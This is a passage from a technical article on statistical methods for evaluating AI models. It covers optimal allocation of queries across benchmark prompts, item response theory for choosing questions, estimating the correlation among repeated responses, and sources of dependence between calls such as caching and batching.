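An older method moves weight to the prompt with the largest d_i and uses a formula to choose the best amount. Starting from equal weights on the five difficulties, it gives an extra quarter of the budget to one end, which raises the D-efficiency from 0.71 to 0.75. Yu's "cocktail" combines this move with the multiplicative update and with exchanges of weight between neighboring prompts. The exchanges can remove a bad prompt in one step, and in Yu's tests the combination was sometimes faster by orders of magnitude.

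*cvxoptdes* (Chau, Segers and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that computes approximate designs with a free convex-optimization solver, so evaluators don't have to program the calculations themselves. It covers D-, G-, A- and I-optimality. A-optimality minimizes the average variance of the parameters, and I-optimality minimizes the average prediction variance. Users can account for unequal noise by giving each prompt a multiplier of 1/σ_i². The G option minimizes the largest raw prediction variance, not the largest standardized one, so with unequal noise it may return different weights from the D option. The paper compares the package with three others in R. Of these, AlgDesign and OptimalDesign also compute approximate designs, and only OptimalDesign offers c-optimality.

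### One parameter per prompt

A straight line lets the answers on one prompt inform predictions about another. Most benchmark scores use no such model. Each prompt has its own unknown success probability, so there are K parameters for K prompts, and f_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. M is then a diagonal matrix with entries w_i/σ_i², and the standardized variance is simply

d_i = 1/w_i

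The check requires the largest 1/w_i to equal K, which happens only if every weight is 1/K. D-optimality therefore gives every prompt the same number of queries, even if some prompts are much noisier than others. For example, a prompt the AI model passes 98% of the time gets as many queries as one it passes half the time.

For the mean score, the right criterion is c-optimality with c = (1/K, …, 1/K)ᵀ. The variance to minimize is cᵀM⁻¹c/B. The same argument from slopes and concavity gives a check for this criterion: when M is invertible, a design is optimal exactly when

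(f_iᵀM⁻¹c)²/σ_i² ≤ cᵀM⁻¹c for every prompt

With one parameter per prompt, the left side is σ_i²/(K²w_i²). If we choose w_i = σ_i/S, where S is the sum of all the σ_i, both sides equal S²/K² for every prompt, so the weights pass the check. For the mean score, each prompt's number of queries should therefore be proportional to its noise standard deviation. At this optimum, one more query would reduce the variance by the same amount on any prompt. This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who derived it for dividing a survey's sample among groups of people.

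Suppose an AI model passes three prompts with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98, and the budget is 100 queries. The noise standard deviations √(q_i(1 − q_i)) are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.14, which add up to 0.94. Neyman allocation gives the prompts about 53, 32 and 15 queries. The efficiency of equal allocation for the mean is

(Σ σ_i)²/(K Σ σ_i²) = 0.8836/1.0788 = 0.82

so an evaluator who divides the queries equally needs about 122 of them to match the precision of 100 well-placed ones. The formula equals 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the σ_i divided by their mean. Equal allocation loses little if the prompts are about equally noisy and a great deal if a few prompts hold most of the noise. In the earlier example with 80 predictable prompts and 20 uncertain ones, its efficiency is only 20%.

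Real benchmarks fall between these examples. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 responses to each of 1,418 problems from six versions of the open Qwen models to estimate the success probabilities. They calculated the variance of each benchmark score under different allocations. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, an allocation based on these probabilities averaged about 40% of the variance of equal allocation. The practical gain is smaller because an evaluator who doesn't know these probabilities has to use some queries to estimate them.

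A third goal is to know every prompt's success probability reasonably well, which means minimizing the largest σ_i²/n_i. The best allocation gives each prompt a number of queries proportional to its noise variance. This makes all the σ_i²/n_i equal, and any other allocation would give at least one prompt fewer queries and a worse estimate. *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) uses this rule as the benchmark for methods that have to learn the variances as they go. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026) interprets the same criterion as controlling the widest confidence interval.

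The three rules divide the 100 queries quite differently:

| Goal | Queries at q = 0.5, 0.9, 0.98 | Standard error of the mean score | Largest standard error of any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 33, 33, 33 | 3.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Mean score | 53, 32, 15 | 3.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Worst prompt | 70, 25, 5 | 3.5 points | 6.0 points |

(The standard errors use the exact weights. Turning the weights into whole queries is a separate problem.)

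The last rule is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which says that a D-optimal design also minimizes the largest standardized variance. The standardized variance is the prediction variance divided by the noise variance of one response. For these prompts, dividing σ_i²/n_i by σ_i² leaves 1/n_i, and equal allocation minimizes the largest 1/n_i. The raw variance keeps the factor σ_i², so a noisier prompt needs more queries to reach the same precision. If all the prompts are equally noisy, minimizing the largest variance of either kind gives equal allocation.

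The D-optimal allocation doesn't depend on the noise levels here because changing the units of the parameters doesn't affect which design is best. Reporting one prompt's score in percent instead of as a fraction multiplies the determinant by the same constant for every design. Unequal noise also only multiplies the determinant by a constant when each prompt has its own parameter. Not depending on units is useful when the parameters have different physical units, but success probabilities all have the same unit, and an error of 9 points matters equally on every prompt. The mean-score or worst-prompt criterion is therefore the better choice for most evaluators.

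The table also shows that, for the mean score, allocating queries in proportion to σ_i² does exactly as well as dividing them equally. Both give a variance of Σ σ_i²/(KB) for any set of prompts. The optimal allocation is proportional to σ_i, so using σ_i² sends too many queries to the noisy prompts, which cancels the whole gain over equal division.

*Monotonic convergence of a general algorithm for computing optimal designs* (Yu, 2009) studies an update that multiplies each weight by the criterion's slope raised to a power λ, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For the mean score, the slope is proportional to σ_i²/w_i². With λ = 1/2, the update reaches Neyman allocation in one step from any positive starting weights. With λ = 1, the same overshoot occurs. Starting from equal weights, the update alternates between weights proportional to σ_i² and equal weights, and never converges.

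c-optimal designs also have a geometric solution, which Gustav Elfving found in 1952. Plot each vector f_i/σ_i together with its mirror image −f_i/σ_i, and draw the smallest convex shape around all these points. Then follow the direction of c from the origin until it leaves the shape. The exit point is a mixture of the plotted points, and the mixing proportions are the optimal weights. For the slope of the five-difficulty line, c = (0, 1)ᵀ leaves the shape at (0, 1), which is halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The point (−1, 1) is the mirror image of (1, −1), so half the queries go to each end. For the mean score with one parameter per prompt, the same construction gives Neyman allocation. *A geometric characterization of c-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression* (2009) extends Elfving's result to nonlinear models with unequal noise.

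Whether noisy prompts should get more queries or fewer depends on whether the prompts share a parameter. Suppose an evaluator grades answers on a continuous scale and assumes that all prompts have the same expected score but different noise. Then there is only one parameter to estimate, M is Σ w_i/σ_i², and the best design sends every query to the least noisy prompt. Neyman allocation gives noisier prompts more queries because, without a shared parameter, precise answers on one prompt contain no information about another.

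Mukherjee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *SPEED*, study the general case, in which features link the conditions and the noise is unequal. They consider a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards, and aim to estimate the average reward of a fixed way of choosing. The criterion they introduce differs from D-, E- and G-optimality. It is c-optimality, with c equal to the weighted average of the feature vectors. Their derivation explicitly assumes independent noise.

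In the five-difficulty example, this c is (1, 0)ᵀ, because the mean score is the height of the line at difficulty 0. If the noise is the same at every difficulty, equal weights and the two-end design both estimate the mean with variance σ²/B. Moving all the queries to the ends therefore improves the slope estimate without making the mean estimate worse, as long as the scores lie on a line. Otherwise, the two-end design can give a biased estimate of the mean.

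### When the best design depends on the answer

The calculations so far need the σ_i but not the regression parameters. That separation fails for pass/fail scores, because the success probability determines the noise. It is also unnatural to put probabilities on a straight line, which eventually goes below 0 or above 1. A logistic model avoids this by setting

q_i = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x_i)))

One query on prompt i then contributes the matrix q_i(1 − q_i) f_i f_iᵀ. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* points out that this matrix has the same form as in ordinary linear regression with unequal noise, except that q_i(1 − q_i) replaces 1/σ_i².

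The factor q_i(1 − q_i) changes which prompts are useful. A prompt that the AI model passes half the time provides the most information in the logistic model, but the least if the probabilities lie on a straight line, because its results have the most noise. In the logistic model, a small change in β₀ + β₁x_i changes the success probability by q_i(1 − q_i) times as much. Information is the square of this sensitivity divided by the noise variance, which is also q_i(1 − q_i), so one factor of q_i(1 − q_i) is left. Prompts that the AI model almost always passes or fails provide little information about the curve because their success rates barely change with its parameters.

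A D-optimal design balances this against the benefit of spreading the difficulties apart. Without restrictions on difficulty, the best design puts half the queries where the AI model succeeds 82% of the time and half where it succeeds 18% of the time. But to find those difficulties, the evaluator has to know β₀ and β₁, the parameters the experiment is supposed to estimate. A design that is optimal for one guess at these parameters is called locally optimal.

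A wrong guess can be expensive. If the curve is gentle, the AI model might pass the easiest of the five prompts 82% of the time and the hardest 18% of the time, and the two ends are the best places to query. If the curve is twice as steep, those success rates occur at difficulties −0.5 and 0.5 instead. These are the D-efficiencies of three designs under each curve:

| Design | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
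|---|---|---|
| Half at each of ±1 | 100% | 58% |
| Half at each of ±0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| A quarter at each of ±1 and ±0.5 | 92% | 83% |

The last design is not the best under either curve, but it loses at most 17%. Pronzato describes two systematic ways to find such compromises. Average-optimal design optimizes the expected value of the criterion over a range of plausible parameters, and minimax design optimizes its worst value. Both preserve the convexity used in the proof, so each has its own equivalence theorem, but they may require more distinct prompts than a locally optimal design. The evaluator can also update the design as answers come in.

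Evaluators face the same problem when they use item response theory to choose benchmark questions. In the two-parameter version, a model of ability θ answers question j correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j))), where b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the success rate rises with ability. One answer contributes information a_j²p(1 − p) about θ, which is largest, at a_j²/4, when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability.

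In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a training run with 50 checkpoints of rising ability and computed the information from each question in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult by the end, so no single set of questions could be optimal for the whole run.

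Their method therefore adapts to each model. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. To evaluate a new model, they give it the question with the most information at its current estimated ability, update the estimate and repeat. They tested the method on checkpoints from six training runs by using scores on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures the same ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 ranks, compared with 20.0 for an existing method of selecting 10 questions.

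A single ability may not be enough to predict a model's performance across many kinds of task. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) describe each model by several abilities, so the information from each question is a matrix. Drawing on Kiefer and Wolfowitz's work, they choose the questions that most reduce the prediction variance over the tasks they want to predict, a criterion they call V-optimality. Their data covered 65 models and 109,564 questions. After a new model had answered 16 questions, the method predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

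Krumdick and colleagues also divided the value of each question by its expected number of tokens, because some questions in their collection used 60 times as many tokens as others. This cut the tokens needed to reach the 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. A similar correction applies to Neyman allocation. If a query on prompt i costs c_i and the budget is a sum of money, the best n_i is proportional to σ_i/√c_i. A prompt that costs 60 times as much per query as an equally noisy one should therefore get about an eighth as many queries.

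*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies D-optimality to an AI agent that its developers keep changing. At each step, the method selects the unanswered question with the largest value of p(1 − p)αᵀI⁻¹α, where α describes how the question depends on the agent's abilities and I is the information collected so far. This value is the standardized variance d_i, up to a constant, with p(1 − p) in place of 1/σ_i². According to the paper, the selected questions are informative but not representative, so the agent's raw pass rate on them may not be close to its pass rate on the full benchmark. An evaluator using this method has to report the estimated ability or use the fitted model to predict the full score.

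Treating the estimated difficulties as exact can also lead to quite different choices of questions, particularly for strong models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) ranks questions in two ways, by their information at the single best estimate of each difficulty and by their average information over the plausible difficulties. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 at the 25th percentile of the models' range of ability and −0.40 at the 75th. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) deals with unknown ability by adding up each question's information over many existing models and choosing the questions with the highest totals. Every new model then gets the same fixed test, which is simpler to run but may be less precise for any one model.

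Taken literally, the theory for a single known ability would spend the entire budget on the most informative question. Hofmann and colleagues instead use each question at most once. Their statistical model assumes that answers are independent once the ability is fixed, so it treats repeating a question the same as asking another one with equal difficulty and discrimination. But only repeats of the same question share a prompt effect.

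## Measuring the correlation among repeated samples

An evaluator can estimate ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from the prompt effect, by running a pilot that queries every prompt the same small number of times, at least twice. A model that fails a prompt once may fail it every time or only half the time, so one query per prompt is enough to estimate the total variance, τ² + σ², but not to separate τ² from σ².

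### Estimating ρ from a pilot

Suppose each of K prompts gets n runs, and the model passes prompt i in a fraction q̂_i of them. The average sampling noise is estimated first:

σ̂² = average of [n/(n − 1)] q̂_i(1 − q̂_i)

Without the factor n/(n − 1), the estimate would be too low, because q̂_i comes from the same few runs and lies closer to them than the true success probability does.

The pass rates vary more than the true success probabilities, since each one also contains sampling noise. That noise has an average variance of σ²/n, so we subtract it. If s² is the sample variance of the pass rates (their squared deviations from the mean, added up and divided by K − 1), then

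τ̂² = s² − σ̂²/n

ρ̂ = τ̂²/(τ̂² + σ̂²)

Here is a pilot with eight prompts and three runs each:

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Pass rate | Within-prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| D | pass | fail | pass | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| E | fail | fail | pass | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| F | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |
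| G | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |
| H | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.083, which is σ̂². The pass rates have a sample variance of 0.222, so τ̂² = 0.222 − 0.083/3 = 0.194 and ρ̂ = 0.194/0.278 = 0.70. The design effect for three runs is 1 + 2 × 0.70 = 2.4, so these 24 answers give about as much information about the wider pool as 10 answers to separate prompts.

In practice, eight prompts are far too few to estimate ρ reliably. If just one sample for prompt C had failed, ρ̂ would have been 0.54. When the prompts are about equally hard, τ̂² can be negative, and evaluators then usually set it to zero.

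To test how well a small pilot estimates ρ, Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two or three runs on a random half of their programming problems and compared the result with an estimate from the other half. The average error was 0.10 to 0.11 with two runs and 0.09 to 0.11 with three. With all five runs on both halves, the error was still 0.08 because the halves contained different problems. So once each prompt has two or three runs, adding prompts improves the estimate more than adding runs does.

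### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues also provide the most detailed measurements for individual models. They gave 100 problems to 16 models from five providers, using one prompt template with long instructions and one with short instructions. Each model attempted each problem five times per template. Five requests to GPT-4.1 for one problem returned nothing, so they dropped that problem for every model. That left 16 × 2 × 99 × 5 = 15,840 judged runs.

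With the long instructions, ρ ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.744; with the short ones, the median was 0.774. These figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the team's control. Even with 495 runs per model, individual estimates are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash is 0.44 to 0.71.

The correlations are high because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repeats can refine the estimates only for the other 20%.

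For a score meant to cover new problems, this limits how much repetition can help. The effective sample size per problem cannot exceed 1/ρ, so even unlimited repeats reduce the variance by at most that factor, which had a median of 1.34 and a maximum of 1.71. Because the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Five runs achieve most of this narrowing, since sampling noise then makes up only 6.4% of the score's variance for the median model. The best number of repeats also depends on what a new problem costs. The limit does not apply if the evaluator cares only about these 99 problems.

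The remaining uncertainty is large enough to make the ranking unclear. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems instead of treating every run as independent, they could not separate the two models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs at the 95% level.

These numbers come from one benchmark at one temperature. The team set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it, while studies that give a model several attempts commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. A higher temperature would probably increase σ² and lower ρ. Many of the problems also had success probabilities close to 0 or 1. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have more sampling noise for repeats to average out. Some of the measured noise also came from the judge, because identical code can pass on one submission and exceed the time limit on the next. About 7% of the runs exceeded the limit.

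### Why studies report different correlations

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven open models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated each item ten times at temperature 0.7, under three versions of the instructions, giving 52,500 judgments. ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct. For the model and instructions with the lowest correlation, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.81 independent ones, and twenty would be equivalent to only 1.89.

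This range measures a different quantity from the one for coding problems, although the two ranges are similar. The study calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers, which excludes the difference in acceptance rates between the two groups. For example, if a judge accepts every correct answer with probability 0.9 and every incorrect one with probability 0.1, ρ is zero within each group because all its items have the same acceptance probability. If half the answers are correct, ρ across all items is 0.64.

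The study's values would therefore have been higher if it had pooled the two groups. For Qwen3-32B with the standard instructions, ρ was 0.72 within groups. If the model's errors are evenly split between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers, ρ rises to about 0.93 over all items.

The correlation within groups means that the judges found some correct answers, and some incorrect ones, consistently harder to classify than others. A standard statistical model ignores this correlation and assumes the ratings are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings.

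The kind of score also matters. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten wordings of the request and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and wording. They then divided the variance of two scores, the originality of the ideas and their number:

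| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Wording and model in combination | 12% | 11% |
| Repeats of the same wording on the same model | 11% | 34% |

When an evaluator tests only one model, the model's share of the variance drops out, and the combined effect of wording and model becomes part of the prompt effect. A typical ρ is then (36 + 12)/(36 + 12 + 11), or about 0.81, for originality and about 0.31 for the number of ideas in the same responses. The ten prompts were versions of one task, so these values reflect sensitivity to wording, not differences in difficulty between tasks.

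In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) reports a much lower correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. The audit scored 8,830 responses to 350 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. The responses came from eight versions of Google's Gemini under three sets of safety instructions, mostly with one response per combination of prompt, version and instructions. Differences between the versions and between the instructions therefore counted as variation within a prompt, which lowered ρ. When we pool all 12 models in Haase and colleagues' data and group the responses only by wording, the same effect lowers ρ for originality from 0.82 to 0.36.

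A low ρ can still produce a large design effect when each prompt has many responses. Keough had about 25 responses per prompt, so the design effect was 5.15 and the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The reported standard errors were too small by a factor of about 2.3. Zhou and colleagues' median correlation of 0.744 gives a smaller design effect, 3.98, with five runs per prompt.

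Temperature also affects ρ. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) presented 20 models with 225 scenarios, each offering two defensible choices that reflect different cultural values. At temperature 0, with 30 or 50 runs per scenario, ρ ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 and its median was 0.985. Each model gave thousands of responses, but the median effective sample size was 227, about the number of scenarios.

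A model can become more repeatable without becoming less sensitive to the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) lowered the temperature of a Qwen model judging answers. Its repeated verdicts became more consistent, but the estimated effect of the instructions' wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Some of the variance moved from the repeats to the wordings, as Miller predicted.

The measurements compare different things:

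| Study | Responses that share a cluster | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One model, one coding problem, temperature 0.3 | 0.59–0.95 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | One model, one item, compared only with items of the same true state, temperature 0.7 | 0.50–0.93 |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | One model, one wording of a single task, default settings | about 0.82 |
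| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | One model, one wording of a single task, default settings | about 0.31 |
| Didenko and colleagues | One model, one scenario, temperature 0 | 0.75–1.00 |
| Keough | One prompt, eight models, three sets of instructions | 0.17 |

An evaluator can't apply a value from this table to another benchmark. Even the choice of pilot prompts changes the estimate of ρ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates how much of the variance in agents' scores comes from differences between agent configurations. It warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations and inflate the correlation. Similarly, a pilot that mixes an easy benchmark with a hard one gives a higher ρ than either would alone.

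Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting ρ with accuracy. They argue that when developers replace one part of an agent system, an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if ρ also rises. Zhou and colleagues' data suggest that this rule is too strict. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same sampling noise, with σ̂² of 0.041 and 0.039, but ρ was 0.83 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 for Gemini. Gemini passed 87% of its runs and GPT-4.1-mini passed 59%, so replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini would raise accuracy by 28 points but break the rule because ρ would fall. For pass/fail scores, τ² + σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so when a model passes nearly everything, its scores can't vary much between problems. The within-prompt variance, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting, is a better measure of consistency.

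### Why a high ρ doesn't show call dependence

All the correlations above can arise even when every call is independent, because two answers to the same prompt share its success probability. The call dependence, r, is the correlation that remains after we fix that probability.

A pilot can't separate the two. If calls on the same prompt have correlation r, then on average σ̂² estimates σ²(1 − r), and τ̂² estimates τ² + rσ². The estimated correlation is approximately

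ρ̂ ≈ ρ + r(1 − ρ)

A result of 0.744 could come from ρ = 0.744 with independent calls, or from ρ = 0.70 with r = 0.15. The distinction hardly matters to an evaluator interested in new prompts, because the total variance of the score is the same. But if only these prompts matter, r = 0.15 would make the standard error calculated from five runs per prompt too small by a factor of about 1.4.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses two calls per problem to predict how accurate a majority vote over more calls would be. In one test on 128 problems, a cache designed to mislead this method returned each fresh answer three times in a row. The first two calls then always agreed, so the range of predictions shrank to a single value. The actual accuracy with more calls differed from that value by up to 0.78 percentage points.

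Zhou and colleagues looked for dependence in their own data and found none. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points across runs one to five. On problems with mixed results, neighboring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%. These checks are weak because the run numbers don't show the order in which the provider processed the requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future studies timestamp their requests or interleave them.

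### A test that compares sessions

To detect call dependence, an evaluator can repeat one prompt in several sessions. A session is a group of calls made close together, under whatever conditions the service has at the time. Because the prompt and the model stay the same, differences in difficulty can't affect the result. If a session has R independent calls, its mean score has variance

q(1 − q)/R

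If calls in the same session have correlation r and calls in different sessions are independent, the variance of the mean with R calls per session is 1 + (R − 1)r times as large as it would be if all calls were independent.

Suppose a model passes a prompt half the time and is run on it in ten sessions of 20 calls each. If the calls are independent, the ten session means should have a standard deviation of √(0.25/20) = 0.112. A correlation of only 0.05 between calls in the same session raises it to 0.156.

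The observed standard deviation also varies by chance, so the evaluator needs a threshold. For S sessions with means q̂_s and an overall mean q̄, the statistic

X² = Σ (q̂_s − q̄)²/[q̄(1 − q̄)/R]

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom when the calls are independent. With ten sessions, the 5% threshold is 16.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.153 in this example. Dividing X² by S − 1 gives the factor by which the variance exceeds its expected value, and subtracting 1 and dividing by R − 1 turns that into an estimate of r. For a standard deviation of 0.156, the factor is 1.95 and r is 0.95/19 = 0.05.

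With two hundred calls on one prompt, this test detects an r of 0.05 only about half the time. Making two hundred calls on each of ten prompts and adding up their X² values would detect it more than 99% of the time, provided that session effects on different prompts are independent. The prompts should have success probabilities near one-half, because a prompt that the model always passes has no variation to compare.

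The sessions should cover the conditions the evaluator suspects, such as busy and quiet hours or weekdays and weekends. Multiple prompts should be in random order within each session. The test can't detect dependence that stays constant across sessions. For instance, a permanent cache that returns one stored answer to every call would make the session means equal. Evaluators should therefore also look for identical responses, since long answers sampled at an ordinary temperature should almost never match word for word. A spread far below 0.112 is also suspicious and could mean that every session used the same list of random seeds.

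Even a small r matters when an allocation puts many queries on a few prompts. With r = 0.05, 250 calls on one prompt in one session provide only as much information as about 19 independent calls, and more calls in that session could never raise this above 20. Spreading the 250 calls over 25 sessions of ten raises it to about 172.

### Evidence on what makes calls dependent

The argument for independence is that calls to most model services are stateless, meaning that the model receives only the prompt sent with each call and earlier calls cannot influence the response. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, treats each response as an independent observation on this basis.

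Statelessness prevents one answer from directly influencing the next, but two answers can still be correlated if something else affects both. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists caches, serving routes and snapshots of retrieved documents among the things that requests may share. It treats independence as an assumption evaluators have to justify, and recommends recording the order of requests and the service that handled them.

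Response caching is the clearest case of correlation among repeated samples. As *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) explains, a simple cache returns the stored response whenever a program sends the same prompt again, even if the program needs a fresh sample. All repeats then have r = 1. Such caches are often part of the evaluator's own software, so the evaluator can switch them off. Prompt caching, which many providers offer, reuses the computation for the input text but still samples a new answer.

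Batching has subtler effects. Servers process many users' requests together, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can change the model's choice of token when the top two scores are nearly equal. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top-scoring token on 1.0% of prompts.

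This variation can make calls correlated when they are sent together and share a batch or a busy period. If each call lands in an unrelated batch, batching only adds independent noise. We can estimate the possible size of the correlation from *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, where the largest change in any token's score averaged 0.28. Suppose a one-token answer is right half the time, and server conditions raise its log-odds by 0.28 in half of the sessions and lower them by 0.28 in the rest. The success probability then moves between 0.43 and 0.57, which gives r of about 0.02. The size of the effect is unknown for long answers, where one changed token can alter everything after it.

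At temperature 0 the sampling noise disappears, and most of the remaining variation comes from the serving system. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* investigates this variation. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its main conclusion, that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably. Didenko and colleagues report that the company got 80 different responses from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. After it replaced the calculations with versions that don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 were identical.

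An evaluator who uses a commercial service usually can't control this. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical AI agents, points out that the batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment. At temperature 0, its measure of variation between identical runs fell to zero for three of four models that the team ran locally, but stayed at 0.023 for a model hosted by a provider. Calls at temperature 0 under the same serving conditions give the same answer, so repeated calls add information only if they sample different conditions.

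Fixed seeds can either cause dependence among repeated samples or help remove it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an update to SGLang, a program for running open models, that makes output reproducible even above temperature 0. Users can set a seed for each request. Repeating a prompt with the same seed returns the same output and adds no information, while using a different seed for each run gives separate random draws that batching doesn't affect. The average slowdown is about 34%. Not every service offers this option, and *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface at the time had no seed setting.

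The same paper tested for serving drift by running GPT-4.1 on one task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster on the weekend, and average performance was relatively stable. Five days are too few to rule out a small effect, and the studies of day-to-day changes described earlier gave mixed results.

The published design closest to the session test is in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. The study gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the model version and settings fixed. Roughly 700 sessions of ten calls are enough to detect a session correlation of 0.02 more than 90% of the time. The study looked for daily and weekly cycles, a narrower question than whether calls in the same session are correlated.

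No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate r for a current commercial model. Evidence is also missing on how often providers return cached responses or send repeated calls to the same server. For calls at an ordinary temperature with fresh random draws, r is probably close to zero because the sampling step is independent. This expectation is inferred from how the systems work and has not been tested directly. It is much less reliable at temperature 0 or when an evaluator sends hundreds of repeats of one prompt in a single burst.

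Developers rarely publish even the simpler correlation, ρ. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none described the dependence between responses. One of them, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card gives neither the number of harmful responses nor ρ. Depending on ρ, those 1,640 responses could provide only as much information as 328 independent ones. Kaur recommends that developers publish the number of responses per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size with every such result.

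## Effects common to all of one model's answers

A deviation shared by all of one model's answers harms the allocation less than any other kind of correlation. It makes conclusions about other models less certain, but for most goals the best prompt weights are the same as if the queries were independent.

The deviation counts as error only when the quantity being estimated concerns more than the tested model. The model effect, with variance ω², shifts all of a model's scores together. Models can also differ in how steeply their scores fall as prompts get harder, so a general treatment lets every regression parameter vary between models. Statisticians developed this theory for medical and biological studies in which each patient or animal has its own response curve, and here each AI model corresponds to one patient or animal.

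### A floor that more queries cannot lower

Suppose a model's expected score on prompt i is f_iᵀb. Its coefficients are b = β + u, where β is the average over a population of models and u is this model's deviation, with mean zero and covariance matrix D. The population might be all the models that one training recipe could produce with different random seeds. If we stack the B scores in a vector y and the matching feature vectors in a matrix F, then

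y = F(β + u) + ε

where ε is the sampling noise. A linear estimator Ay is unbiased for β only if AF is the identity matrix. Its error is therefore

Ay − β = AFu + Aε = u + Aε

The deviation u passes through unchanged, whichever A we choose. The best A is the one that makes the noise term Aε smallest, which is the same weighted least squares as before. Its noise term has covariance M⁻¹/B, where M is the information matrix per query for independent queries. Since u and ε are uncorrelated, the covariances add:

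Cov(β̂) = M⁻¹/B + D

For pass/fail scores, the noise variance q(1 − q) differs between models. The formula still holds if each σ_i² in M is an average over the population of models.

More queries to one model cannot reduce the covariance below D. Freise, Holling and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Design for Estimating the Mean Ability over Time*, similarly note that adding items to an ability test cannot remove the part of the covariance due to differences between people, which only testing more people can reduce. If J models all follow the same plan with B queries each, the covariance is (M⁻¹/B + D)/J, a result that Schwabe and Schmelter (2006), in *On Optimal Design in Random Coefficient Regression Models and Alike*, derive for any group of units treated alike.

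In the straight-line example with σ² = 0.2 and 250 queries at each end of the difficulty range, the slope had a standard error of 0.020. If slopes vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.03, estimating the average slope from one model gives a standard error of 0.036. Doubling the queries to that model reduces it to 0.033, and no number of queries brings it below 0.03. Dividing the original 500 queries equally between two models gives 0.029, and among ten gives 0.022. When the total number of queries is fixed, spreading them over more models always helps, although training another model usually costs far more than querying one.

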